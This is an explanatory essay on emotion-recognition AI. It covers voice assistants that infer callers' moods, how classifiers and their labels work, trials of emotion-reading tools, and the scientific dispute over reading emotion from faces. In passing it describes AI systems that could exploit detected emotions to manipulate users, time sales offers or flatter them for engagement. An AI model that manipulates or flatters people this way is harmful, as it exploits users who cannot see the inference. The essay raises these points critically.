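# AI systems that read users' emotions, and users who cannot read the systems

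## How machines infer emotion and what users cannot see

Affective computing is the design of computers that detect, respond to or simulate human emotion. In its best-known branch, emotion recognition, software infers a person's emotional state from their face, voice, body or writing. Companies first sold it in specialised products, such as tools that scored faces for marketers or flagged aggressive voices in prisons and on public transport. Ordinary voice assistants now include it too.

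A caller might ring a phone company about a wrong bill and get a voice assistant. By the third attempt to explain the problem, the caller's voice is higher and faster, and the assistant's replies have become slower, softer and more apologetic, but neither side mentions the change.

Developers advertise this behaviour. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) described a new Google voice model as better than an earlier one at recognising pitch and pace and at adjusting its replies when users express frustration or confusion. They named the phone company Verizon among the firms that had given good feedback. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly while resolving an issue and empathetically when a user is frustrated.

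Another party can now work out something of how the caller feels, but the caller has gained no comparable view of that party. This asymmetry exists when a system infers a user's emotions and the user cannot see the inference, its use, or the system's workings and aims. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) uses "emotional asymmetry" more narrowly, to mean that an AI agent can assess the user's state from words, voice and face while the user cannot read the agent in return. That definition leaves out a good deal of what the caller cannot see. The missing pieces are best considered separately, because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

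### What the caller does not know

The caller may not know that the assistant is reading their emotions. The softer voice is the only sign, and a poor one, because a first-time caller does not know how the assistant sounds to people who are not annoyed.

Even a caller who knows about the system cannot tell what it inferred. A raised voice might mean anger, but it might also mean a bad line, poor hearing or a passing lorry, and a caller who never sees the estimate has no chance to correct it. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden, adds that the models' opacity makes this worse, because a conclusion about someone's emotional state is hard to understand or challenge when nobody can follow the steps from input to output.

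The word "angry" in a database does not show how the company uses that inference. Making the assistant's tone gentler is about the mildest possible use. The company could also use the same estimate to decide whether the caller reaches a human being, or when the assistant brings up a more expensive contract, and could keep it on file. Prégent's survey of the market finds emotion recognition used to help people choose their next song and to help employers assess whether a person is suitable for a job. Rosenberg worries most about a feedback loop in which an agent tries to influence the user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats, much as a thermostat keeps checking the temperature and switching the heater on or off. He is describing a design that present technology allows, and he offers no measurements of a product that works this way.

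The caller also cannot tell whether the assistant's apologetic tone means anything. Displayed emotion is emotional language, tone or facial expression produced by a machine, whether or not any emotion lies behind it. Rosenberg holds that such displays are entirely fabricated and reflect no emotional state in the agent, but the caller's difficulty doesn't depend on this claim. OpenAI lists GPT-Realtime-2's empathetic voice under "more controllable tone and delivery". A tone that a developer can set is evidence of the setting, but only weak evidence of anything else, including whether the company intends to fix the bill.

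Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A caller who hears a recorded notice at the start of the call that software analyses their voice would still not know the result, and even a live score on a screen would not explain how the result is used. Neither the notice nor the score would help the caller decide how seriously to take the apology.

Phone calls between two people are similar, up to a point. A human agent also hears the caller's irritation, rarely mentions it, and may answer in a calm voice learned in training. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings. Rosenberg writes that dealings with human salespeople have no equivalent to the relationship between an AI agent with a file of personal data on a user and a user who knows nothing about the agent. That seems a little strong, because a good salesperson with a customer file comes fairly close.

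Between people, however, the limits fall on both sides. The caller can also hear the human agent, including some of the boredom or impatience the agent would rather hide, because people control their voices imperfectly. Both also rely on the same faculties, so a lifetime of listening to voices gives people a rough idea of what their own reveals. They have no such idea of what software might infer from their keystrokes, or from the more than 790 points on the body that the Kopernica emotion-sensing platform tracks, according to Prégent. A human agent's impression of one call mostly fades, whereas a platform can keep a record of each user's reactions and carry it over to the next conversation, which may take place in a different voice and under a different name.

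### From signal to estimate

A dedicated classifier is software built only to recognise emotion. First, a camera, microphone, wearable sensor or keyboard records the person. A distorted phone line or low-resolution video at this stage degrades every later step.

Next, the software reduces the recording to features, which are measurements that its designers expect to vary with emotion. For the face, the classic features are action units, which are coded movements of particular facial muscles. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow, and action unit 12 is the pull on the corners of the lips that makes a smile. Many systems estimate these movements by marking key points on the face and calculating how much the distances between them differ from those in the neutral face. An action unit describes only a movement, so inferring anger from a lowered brow requires a separate assumption, and psychologists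 dispute how far that assumption holds.

Systems that infer emotion from the voice usually measure pitch, loudness, tempo and pauses, along with numerical summaries of the sound's frequencies. Fu's (2025) textbook, *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, covers these alongside facial expression, brain signals and the electrical activity of the heart and muscles. Words can also reveal emotion: "I have told you this three times" conveys irritation even in a transcript. However, the EU's AI Act uses "emotion recognition" only for inference from biometric data, so inference from text alone falls outside the legal term.

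Sensors can measure heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active. Engineers like these signals because people cannot easily control them, and early developers worried a lot about users who hide their true feelings. Prégent traces the hope of reading hidden feelings from the body back to William Marston, who proposed in 1917 to catch deceptive suspects by monitoring their heartbeat and blood pressure.

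A model then turns the features into an estimate. There are roughly three ways to build one:

- In a rule-based system, people write every rule by hand. Prégent's example is a rule that classifies a person as surprised if their heart rate is above 120, their eyes are wide and their mouth is open.
- In classical machine learning, people still choose the features, but the software finds the statistical pattern that links them to emotions in a set of labelled examples.
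- In deep learning, a neural network works out the useful features as well, directly from large amounts of images, sound or text. Developers now prefer this approach, and it is the one whose intermediate steps are hardest to interpret.

Many current products are multimodal, meaning they combine several kinds of signal. This usually improves performance, but it also creates a new difficulty when the signals conflict, as when a caller says "that's just great" in a tense voice.

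Systems report emotions in one of two forms. Some give categories, often as scores that shift from moment to moment, such as 80 per cent afraid, 10 per cent surprised, 5 per cent angry and 5 per cent sad. Others place the person on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). To take illustrative numbers on scales from −1 to 1, the caller with the wrong bill might score −0.6 for valence and 0.7 for arousal, a bored caller −0.3 and −0.6, and a delighted one 0.8 and 0.6. The scales avoid assigning every state to a named category, and they suit signals like skin conductance, which tracks activation fairly well but is nearly useless for telling pleasant excitement from unpleasant. However, quite different emotions can get the same scores. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, which is one reason some datasets add a third scale,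 dominance, for how much in control the person feels.

### Where the labels come from

A model that learns from examples needs each one to come with an answer, called a label. In emotion recognition, the label is an emotion name or score attached to a face, a clip or a sentence. Nobody can check these labels just by looking, as they could with a photograph labelled "dog", because feelings aren't visible. Prégent lists the substitutes that developers use. Annotators watch or listen and write down what they think the person felt, or participants report their own feelings. Failing that, developers use a proxy, as a film service might treat clicks as a sign of enjoyment.

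Many of the people in older collections of face images were posing, so the label "angry" meant that someone had told them to look angry. Newer collections avoid much of this problem by using video and sound of spontaneous behavior, but an annotator typically still chooses the emotion label.

Imagine that ten seconds of the caller's complaint end up in such a collection. Three raters listen. Two choose "angry" and one chooses "neutral", so the dataset records "angry". The caller, had anyone asked, would have said that they were frightened of going overdrawn. During training the model assigns a probability to each emotion, and the training procedure penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the recorded label (commonly the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability). Over many thousands of clips this pushes the model towards P(label | signal), the chance that raters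 would settle on a given label when they hear a given sound. What most buyers want is P(feeling | signal). The two are connected:

P(feeling | signal) = the sum, over all labels, of P(feeling | label, signal) × P(label | signal)

The training data can be used to estimate the second factor in each product but not the first, because nobody recorded what the people in the clips felt. Collecting more clips of the same kind would only improve the estimate of what raters would write.

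If a company tests a classifier on rater-labelled clips and reports 80 per cent accuracy, the software matched the raters' labels on 80 per cent of the clips. Matching raters is arguably the right target for a phone company that wants to know how its customers come across to other people, but it is a much weaker basis for a claim about what a particular caller feels.

Self-reports get closer to the feeling than observers' labels do, but people report after the event, in whatever vocabulary the form offers, and they can be wrong or unwilling to say. Prégent quotes a 2007 definition of a "ground-truth emotion" from Truong, van Leeuwen and Neerincx, which requires that most observers agree on the emotion and that the person actually felt it. That standard is sensible, but a dataset that met it would need both raters and a self-report for every clip, and would have to drop the clips on which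 they conflict, which are probably the most useful for training a classifier. A more recent proposal is to keep all the annotations, along with how confident each annotator was, instead of reducing them to one label. This at least preserves the disagreement among raters.

### From facial coding to conversational models

In 1978 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, the manual that defines the action units. Ekman also argued that each of a small number of basic emotions has its own facial pattern, which is the same across human populations. Together, the manual and the theory gave engineers something to measure and a scheme for inferring emotions from the measurements.

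Computer scientists showed little interest in emotion before the 1990s. Many shared the view, common among philosophers and psychologists of the time, that reasoning was separate from emotion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that researchers overlooked what they would not have known how to program. Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* (1997) gave the field its name and its founding programme. Picard complained that computers could not sense what is important to people and made decisions by brittle rules. She proposed machines that recognise emotions, communicate them and even "have" them, at least in the ways that help with interaction and decisions. The project therefore included both reading users' emotions and displaying emotion to them from the beginning.

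Commercial classifiers followed in the 2010s. In 2016 Amazon launched Rekognition, a cloud service that it said could recognise happiness, anger, confusion and several other states from facial features. Microsoft released a rival service that year and claimed that the emotions it detected were universal across cultures. Apple bought Emotient, a start-up with a similar product. All of these were dedicated classifiers that took a face as input and returned a list of emotions.

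Developers train large language models to continue and answer human language, not to recognise emotion. But a fitting reply to an angry sentence differs from a fitting reply to a cheerful one, so a model that learns to produce fitting replies also learns a good deal about emotional state. This has been true of text since the first capable chatbots, but voice required a change in design. Earlier voice assistants converted speech to text, losing the speaker's tone, then passed the text to a language model and read the answer aloud. OpenAI's gpt-realtime, released for general use in 2025, processes speech directly and can register cues such as laughter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's real-time API picks up laughter, accents, and switches languages*. TechTarget quoted Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who described it as unifying speech recognition, reasoning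 and speech generation in a single model.

This affects what anyone can see or switch off. Suppose the phone company had used a dedicated classifier. Its software would have a field that read "anger: 0.8" and a rule that chose a calmer voice when the number passed some threshold. An engineer could log that field, show it to the caller, delete it or disconnect the classifier. A single voice model turns sound directly into sound, and whatever distinguishes an irritated caller from a contented one is spread across the same internal numbers the model uses for grammar and the details of the bill. Researchers with access to those numbers can look for patterns that track emotion, but that is a research project, and a company that rents the model over the internet normally can't see the numbers.

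Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's older voice models, had a setting called affective dialog that made the model attempt to understand and respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*. Developers turned it on in their code, so callers had no control over it. It's unclear how much control even developers had, since the same audio still went into the same model when the setting was off. Google Cloud now states that only the 2.5 model requires the setting and that the instructions do not apply to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Live, which was announced in September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). It does not state whether the newer model responds to tone by default. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers Gemini 3.8 Live, still explains how to turn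 affective dialog on. A developer who read both pages could reasonably be unsure what the assistant does with a caller's voice, and the caller knows even less.

A caller can ask a voice assistant what emotion it infers. At an OpenAI event in May 2024, a researcher asked ChatGPT to assess his emotions from his face, and it answered aloud that he looked happy and cheerful, with a big smile. That inference was visible because he had requested it. An irritated caller who asks a voice assistant the same question will probably get a plausible answer. But the assistant generates that answer in response to the question, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever made the voice soften a minute earlier.

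A company can also make a general-purpose model work much like the old classifier by instructing it to note the caller's mood after every reply and save the result in a field that the company can inspect or delete. Callers cannot tell from the conversation whether the company has set up the assistant this way.

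## The case for machines that read emotion

A system that cannot tell a frightened person from a contented one will treat both the same way. If a phone company's assistant could not detect irritation, for example, a caller explaining a billing error for the third time would get the same cheerful reply as the first time. People who build emotion-reading systems start from cases like this.

In *Affective computing*, a reply to critics of the field she had founded, Picard (2003) gave Microsoft's animated paperclip as a bad example. This office assistant ignored users' emotions and made joyful expressions just after annoying them, perhaps while they were searching for a way to turn it off.

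Picard's own proposal was fairly modest. Her group at MIT had moved away from naming emotions such as joy and anger, and was trying to tell from people's behavior whether things were going well with a computer or it was annoying them. A company could then compare how frustrating two designs were, and Picard wanted buyers to see the result next to price and performance. She thought that doing significantly better than chance would be useful, and that a conversational system could make up for poor sensing by occasionally asking people how things were going. Complaints about accuracy have much less force here, where a needless "how's it going?" takes the user a few seconds, than when a wrong estimate decides who gets a job.

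Asking people how they feel doesn't always work, however. A nurse can't rely on a patient with advanced dementia to say what is wrong. Picard told the podcast host Christopher Watkin in 2026 that about one person in ten, and about half of autistic people, have alexithymia, which is difficulty noticing or naming one's own emotions. According to Prégent, nearly all research on emotion recognition starts with the aim of helping people who cannot easily produce or recognise emotional expressions, for instance because of Parkinson's disease, dementia or autism.

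Alan Cowen, a psychologist who founded the emotion-reading company Hume AI, made a more ambitious argument in Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots' *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022). He said that an AI that makes decisions for people has to know whether those decisions are good for them, and that emotions determine wellbeing. In his hypothetical example, an owner asks a household robot for the most delicious healthy meal it can make from whatever is in the kitchen, and the robot cooks the cat because nobody has told it not to. A robot that had learned what makes its owner happy from their everyday reactions would have some reason not to cook the cat.

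The weak point in Cowen's argument is that people's reactions show what pleases them, even when it is bad for them. He acknowledged this in TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*, warning that systems optimised for momentary satisfaction can end up flattering users. He wanted developers to aim for long-term happiness, health and social connection. A microphone can't measure those during a conversation, so emotion recognition would supply only part of what his argument needs.

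These arguments support reading users' emotions, but hiding the results from users needs a separate defence. A tutor that detects confusion can tell the student, and Cowen himself said that people should be "privy to how the algorithm is using" their emotional cues.

### Evidence of benefit

In 2019 Voss, Wall and colleagues at Stanford published a randomised trial of Superpower Glass, software that runs on Google's smart glasses and a phone. When a parent or therapist showed an emotion, the glasses displayed a matching emoji and a robotic voice named the emotion. The researchers recruited 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving a standard behavioural therapy. They asked 40 of them to add four 20-minute sessions a week with the glasses for six weeks, while the other 31 continued with therapy alone.

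The children with the glasses improved by 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland scales, a measure of everyday skills based here on parents' reports. The researchers considered this comparable with the gains from standard therapy. But the two groups did not differ significantly on another test of social skills or on two tests of emotion recognition. *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019) reports that the Vineland gain had disappeared six weeks after treatment ended. Thirty-five of the 71 children had dropped out by the end of follow-up, and those with the glasses used them for only about half the recommended time.

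It's doubtful that emotion reading produced even the temporary gain. If the glasses worked by teaching children to recognise expressions, the improvement should have appeared first in the emotion-recognition tests. The children with the glasses also spent extra time playing face to face with a parent, and the parents who rated the children knew which group their child was in. Giving the control group glasses that showed random emojis would have dealt with both problems. An earlier pilot, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, did report better emotion recognition, but it covered 14 families and had no control group.

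The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless gave the therapy "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. Cognoa, the company Wall founded, obtained an exclusive licence, and the developers wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions* that they hoped health insurers would pay for the therapy. Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Furfaro that most autistic children can already recognise emotions and have more trouble knowing what to do about them.

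There is better evidence for technology that trains people to read emotions themselves. *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults* (Reed, Bastiani and colleagues, 2025) compared real with sham training in 184 adults who identified as autistic. The trained group recognised facial emotions more accurately by the fourth session. *Information Technology-Based Intervention on the Socio-Emotional Competence of Individuals with Autism* pooled 20 studies of technology-based programmes and found an average gain in emotion recognition of about 0.8 standard deviations, although results varied widely and eight studies found no significant effect. *From Self-Regulation to Function* describes a trial of Zirkus Empathico, a game that children play with a parent's help. The 42 children who played it did half a standard deviation better on an emotion-recognition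 task than 40 who did other computer training, but the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias.

These programmes reduce the need for a machine that interprets other people. Superpower Glass also differs from the phone assistant in that the child wearing the glasses sees every inference, and the parent whose face the software classifies knows it is doing so. A stronger result would have supported giving users emotional information about others, but would have provided little evidence on whether companies should collect it from users.

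Tutoring is closer to the phone call, because the system reads its own user. *MathBuddy* (2025) tested a maths tutor with 30 people aged 15 to 55, who used it with emotion reading switched on and with it switched off. When emotion reading was on, the software predicted emotions from the student's face and typed text and adapted its teaching to them. Participants rated that version more favourably on a questionnaire about engagement, perceived support and similar matters. This is one of the few designs that changes the emotion reading and leaves the rest of the tutor alone. It can't show that the readings had to be right, since a tutor that offered sympathy at random might have earned similar ratings. The higher ratings also don't show that anybody learned more maths.

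*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) gives some reason to distinguish between the two. When an AI tutor replied to a confused student, acknowledging the difficulty or offering encouragement had no detectable association with whether the student showed more understanding, or was confused again, on the next turn. The authors note that one turn is a very short time, and that kind words might still help students persist. They also cite earlier work in which emotional support improved students' opinions of feedback more consistently than their performance.

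Picard's favourite early example is a conversational character that her student Tim Bickmore built to support people through a month-long exercise programme. One version asked about users' feelings and showed concern, while the other discussed only the exercise. The first version was open about its limited abilities, and users doubted that it really cared, but they still rated it higher for likeability, trust and respect on days 7 and 27. This example has the same limitation, because Picard cites only ratings of this kind and gives no figures for how much anyone exercised.

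Studies of chatbots for emotional support do at least measure symptoms. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an analysis of 32 studies with 6,089 participants, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and of generalised anxiety by about 0.29 standard deviations more than the control conditions. The benefit was small and measured over the short term, and the analysts judged only eight of the studies to be at low risk of bias. They also stopped collecting studies in May 2022, before the current generation of chatbots.

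*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* reports a pilot trial in Hong Kong that assigned 124 people to one or the other. In the chatbot group, average depression scores fell from 5.13 to 3.68 and anxiety scores from 4.74 to 3.4. Symptoms in this group were mostly mild to begin with, and some people would probably have improved anyway. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 in the hotline group did, so the comparison with nurses is hard to trust.

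Neither result isolates the effect of emotion reading. A chatbot might help because it teaches a useful exercise, or because it is available at three in the morning. Better control groups do not necessarily solve this. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. This design can separate the effect of a therapeutic method from that of ordinary conversation with a chatbot, but it does not isolate emotion reading, because both chatbots can pick up emotion from what people type. That would require two chatbots that were identical except that one ignored emotional cues, and it might be unethical to have it ignore a suicidal user. California law also requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for such users.

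Health monitoring provides the most concrete benefit, though arguably not by reading emotion. Picard wears a watch with an FDA-cleared algorithm that looks for seizures in signals from the body. She told Watkin that the watch alerts the wearer, who can cancel a false alarm. If the wearer is unconscious and doesn't respond, it calls for help and sends their location. She said that people are five or six times likelier to survive a dangerous seizure if somebody is with them, but that figure doesn't measure the watch's effect. MIT Media Lab's *When AI Recognizes Emotion, with Rosalind Picard* notes that Picard co-founded the wearables company Empatica, so she also has an interest here.

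The watch came out of affective computing, but it avoids the field's difficulty with labels because doctors can independently check whether someone had a seizure. Picard was much less positive about consumer devices that claim to measure stress, and told Watkin that those claims are usually inaccurate.

### The comparison with therapists

Therapists, nurses and teachers read people's emotions and reveal little of their own in return. A therapist may hear anger in a patient's voice, decide not to mention it yet, and finish the session without mentioning their own mood. Hardly anyone objects to this, so one-sided reading can't be wrong in itself.

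Professional sympathy can also rely more on technique than it appears to. A therapist who advised Picard's group on the exercise character said she expressed empathy by rephrasing what the patient had said and adding some emotion words. Picard was surprised by how formulaic this was, and asked whether it worked when the therapist's own therapist did it to her. She said it did, even though she knew what was happening. Her experience is a good reply to anyone who objects to an empathetic machine only because it feels nothing.

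But patients rely on more than the therapist's feelings. They know that the therapist is reading them, and they came partly for that purpose. The therapist is trained to use the information and has a duty to keep it confidential, and a licensing body can end the career of one who abuses it. These arrangements give patients much less need to see into the therapist's mind, since they don't have to check every inference if somebody else can find and punish misuse.

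Unlike a therapist, the phone company's assistant has no licence to lose. Consumer and data protection law still applies to the company, but its main obligation in the conversation is to itself, and it may be able to use what it learns about the caller's mood against the caller. Therapists have conflicts of interest too, since those who charge by the hour earn more from patients who never get better. Under their professional codes, however, therapists are supposed to end treatment that no longer helps. Picard pointed out to Watkin that the makers of companion apps face a similar temptation, because they earn more the longer people stay. They have no equivalent code under which they should let a user go.

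Good therapists also say unwelcome things. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told Pillay (2026), in *'We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands'*, that comfort from an AI can be good, but that a therapist who is helping someone change will "hold your feet to the fire". A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return has a reason to keep it from saying unwelcome things.

Developers can take on duties voluntarily, and Cowen's company, Hume AI, made a serious attempt to do so. It funded a non-profit, the Hume Initiative, whose ethicists, lawyers and emotion scientists listed the uses of emotion-reading AI that they would and would not support. Hume AI's terms of use required customers to follow the list, which ruled out uses such as mass surveillance. These rules are more specific than most statements of AI principles, but they fall well short of a professional code. The company had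 to enforce them against its own paying customers, and the people whose voices those customers analysed were not parties to the contract.

In January 2026, eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* reported that Cowen and several engineers were joining Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement. A nurse who moves to another hospital keeps the same professional duties, but whether Hume's rules still apply to its technology at Google depends on what the two companies agreed.

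Picard argues that there are always people behind the software who are responsible for it, and that anyone harmed can sue them. This works reasonably well when a watch misses a seizure, but badly when a caller gets a worse offer because the software judged them too tired to argue, since the caller has no way of knowing that this happened.

The comparison does hold when a professional stays in charge. If software on a hospital ward alerts a nurse that a patient seems distressed, the nurse still decides what to do and is responsible for it, and the patient has roughly the same protection as before.

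### The argument from user choice

Many people want machines to respond to their feelings. According to Pillay, the Collective Intelligence Project found in data from 70 countries that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to AI at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters. Marc Brackett, who heads Yale's Center for Emotional Intelligence, offers one explanation. In his studies, only about 35 per cent of people say that as children they had an adult who listened to them with compassion and without judging. Picard calls being understood "psychological oxygen". Picard also told Watkin about a man who learned kinder ways of handling disagreements from a conversational agent, tried them with his wife, and eventually stopped using the agent.

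These users aren't necessarily deceived, either. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, says in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) that many find pretend empathy fairly satisfying while knowing that it isn't authentic. They tell her that people disappoint, judge and abandon you, whereas a chatbot is always there. An outsider needs a better reason to overrule that choice than finding it sad. Harm to wellbeing from companion apps may be such a reason, but users could weigh that harm for themselves if they had the facts.

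The stronger objection is that people who enjoy talking to a chatbot haven't thereby agreed to let the company estimate their mood or keep the estimate. They may never have considered whether it does either, whereas someone who buys the seizure watch knows what it is meant to detect and is alerted each time it detects a possible seizure. The same survey found that many people trust their chatbots more than the companies building them, so it is risky to treat fondness for the product as approval of whatever the company does with it.

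Defenders can reply that people often consent to things they don't understand. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work. But a driver will notice if the brakes fail, whereas when a system times a subscription offer to a user's loneliness, the user sees only the offer. People can't learn to choose better from a bad experience if they never connect it to its cause.

People want others to notice some of their emotional signals, which gives a sort of permission to read them. Picard asks whether it is wrong to recognise that your boss is angry when your boss is yelling at you. It obviously isn't, because the boss wants you to notice and respond. She accepts that the answer could change if you detected the anger secretly and had "nefarious purposes". A caller who says "I have told you this three times" also wants the phone company to notice. It's much less clear that the caller means to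 share the tremor in their voice, and people who type slowly when they are sad aren't doing it to tell a company how they feel.

Cowen argued, according to TWiT, that blanket bans could prevent researchers from finding out whether emotional AI helps or harms people. Picard, by contrast, has called for restrictions on lie detection to cover emotion recognition as well, for example to protect employees, according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Rosalind Picard*. The argument from choice is harder to apply to employees, because someone who needs the job can't easily refuse to be read.

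## The case that emotion cannot be read from outward signals

Picard's yelling boss is easy to read, but emotion-reading software also has to work with subtler signals, such as a lowered brow or faster speech. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much such signals reveal, and the two main camps start from different ideas of what an emotion is.

### Two theories of expression

Basic emotion theory, Ekman's claim that a few basic emotions have the same facial patterns everywhere, underlies the commercial face classifiers of the 2010s. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each has a prototypical expression, which for anger is roughly a scowl with lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. The theory's proponents accept that culture and self-control can make a face depart from the prototype, but they think the match is close enough for an observer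 to infer the feeling. Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, the founder of Hume AI, have since extended the approach to more than 20 emotions.

The theory suits engineers because, as Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link*, it makes recognition independent of the observer. A machine could therefore, in principle, recognize emotion as well as a person can.

Constructionists, of whom Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, doubt that an emotion such as anger has a prototype. In their view, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes, each of which the brain builds from the state of the body, past experience, concepts learned from a culture and the current situation. An angry person might scowl, smile or laugh, depending on what would help at that moment.

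Basic emotion theorists accept that context matters, but they think it adjusts a signal that already has a meaning. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) argues that context helps create the meaning. Barrett's example is a photograph of a woman with her eyes pinched tight and her mouth wide open, apparently screaming in terror. She is Serena Williams, who had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. One photograph proves little, because basic emotion theorists expect exceptions and the question is how common they are.

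Prégent also describes Alan Fridlund's view that facial expressions are strategic messages to other people and don't display inner states at all. Even if this is only partly true, it would be a problem for software that reads emotions. A customer can learn something useful from a polite smile, but software that treats the smile as a measurement of happiness will get the wrong answer.

### Testing the scowl

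Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined how far the evidence justifies reading six emotions from the face. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They point out that anyone who sees a scowl and concludes that the person is angry is reasoning backwards, from an effect to one of its possible causes. Three tests show whether that is safe:

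- Reliability: people scowl when they are angry.
- Specificity: people rarely scowl when they are not angry.
- Generalisability: both patterns hold across different studies, situations and populations.

The review also sets a fourth test, validity, which requires independent evidence that the person was angry. Researchers almost never address it, so the review concentrates on the other three.

For reliability and specificity, the review counts rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. Barrett and colleagues adapted these thresholds from a 1999 paper co-written by Keltner, who is on the other side of the debate, so it would be unfair to accuse them of rigging the standard.

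Scowling is not a reliable sign of anger. According to an article republished by Pocket, meta-analyses show that people in urban cultures scowl about 35 per cent of the time when they are angry, even if partial scowls count, so software that looked for scowls would miss roughly two angry moments in three. The expressions predicted for other emotions are no more reliable. Barrett and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent for individual emotions.

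Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies don't report how often people scowl when they are not angry. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and Prégent adds that they frown in bright sunlight. There is better evidence on the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to be a sign of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

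The best-known evidence on generalisability comes from asking people to label photographs of posed faces. Barrett reports that Western participants choose the expected answer about 85 per cent of the time, and people from cultures less similar to the United States about 72 per cent. But nearly all of these studies give participants a short list of answers, so someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled has to choose something else if "puzzled" isn't on the list.

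People agree less about what a face expresses when they can describe it in their own words. When researchers showed posed faces to the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, 65 per cent called the scowl angry. That is well above chance, but they often called frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry too. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* concludes that there is little evidence of universal emotion perception. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat.

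Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea looks less conclusive than its reputation suggests. He asked Fore people to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story, and American students then guessed the emotion from videotapes. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes the Americans' accuracy in an experiment of this kind as high. Barrett and colleagues give figures of 73 per cent for happiness, 68 for sadness, 51 for anger, 46 for disgust, 27 for surprise and 18 for fear. With six answers to choose from, guessing would give about 17 per cent. The tapes showed only nine people, all posing. By 2019 nobody had published a systematic measurement of how people in small, remote societies move their faces when they actually feel an emotion, so the claim of universality is largely untested there.

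Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that pooled analyses of hundreds of experiments have found no pattern of bodily changes that reliably identifies an emotion.

To find out whether angry people scowl, a researcher first has to know who is angry, and the only available measures depend on somebody's judgement. This is a problem for the critics as well as for anyone who claims that software can detect anger. Some participants may have reported anger that they barely felt, and a short film clip in a laboratory may not make anyone very angry, so the true link between scowls and strong anger could be closer than the figures suggest.

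### The dispute over one set of numbers

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated the pooled analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* When they counted only complete expressions, emotions occurred with their predicted expressions at an average rate of 0.13, or roughly one episode in eight. Including partial expressions raised the rate to 0.23. The average correlation between the reported strength of an emotion and the strength of its predicted expression was 0.30. The researchers concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

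Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in a comment called *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They calculated that the association was up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had underestimated it by leaving some studies out of their main analyses, including ones that compared the same person at different times.

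Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are connected. But squaring it gives 0.09, which means that differences in reported emotion account for about 9 per cent of the variation in people's expressions, far too little to work out what a particular person is feeling.

Comparisons within individuals might matter more to engineers than the argument over averages. Someone known to scowl whenever they are annoyed is easier to read than a stranger, so a system that learned one user's habits could read that user more accurately than these figures suggest.

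### Six million videos

Most of the evidence so far comes from small groups of people in artificial situations. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) tried to address both problems in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, a much larger study of everyday behaviour. According to ZME Science, English-speaking people in India first tagged 16 patterns of facial movement associated with English emotion words. A neural network trained on their tags then searched for the same patterns in six million YouTube videos from 144 countries.

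The researchers compared the expressions with the situations where they appeared, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each kind of expression was associated with its own set of situations, and these associations were 70 per cent preserved across 12 regions of the world. Keltner told Anwar, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the result supports Darwin's theory that facial expressions of emotion are universal.

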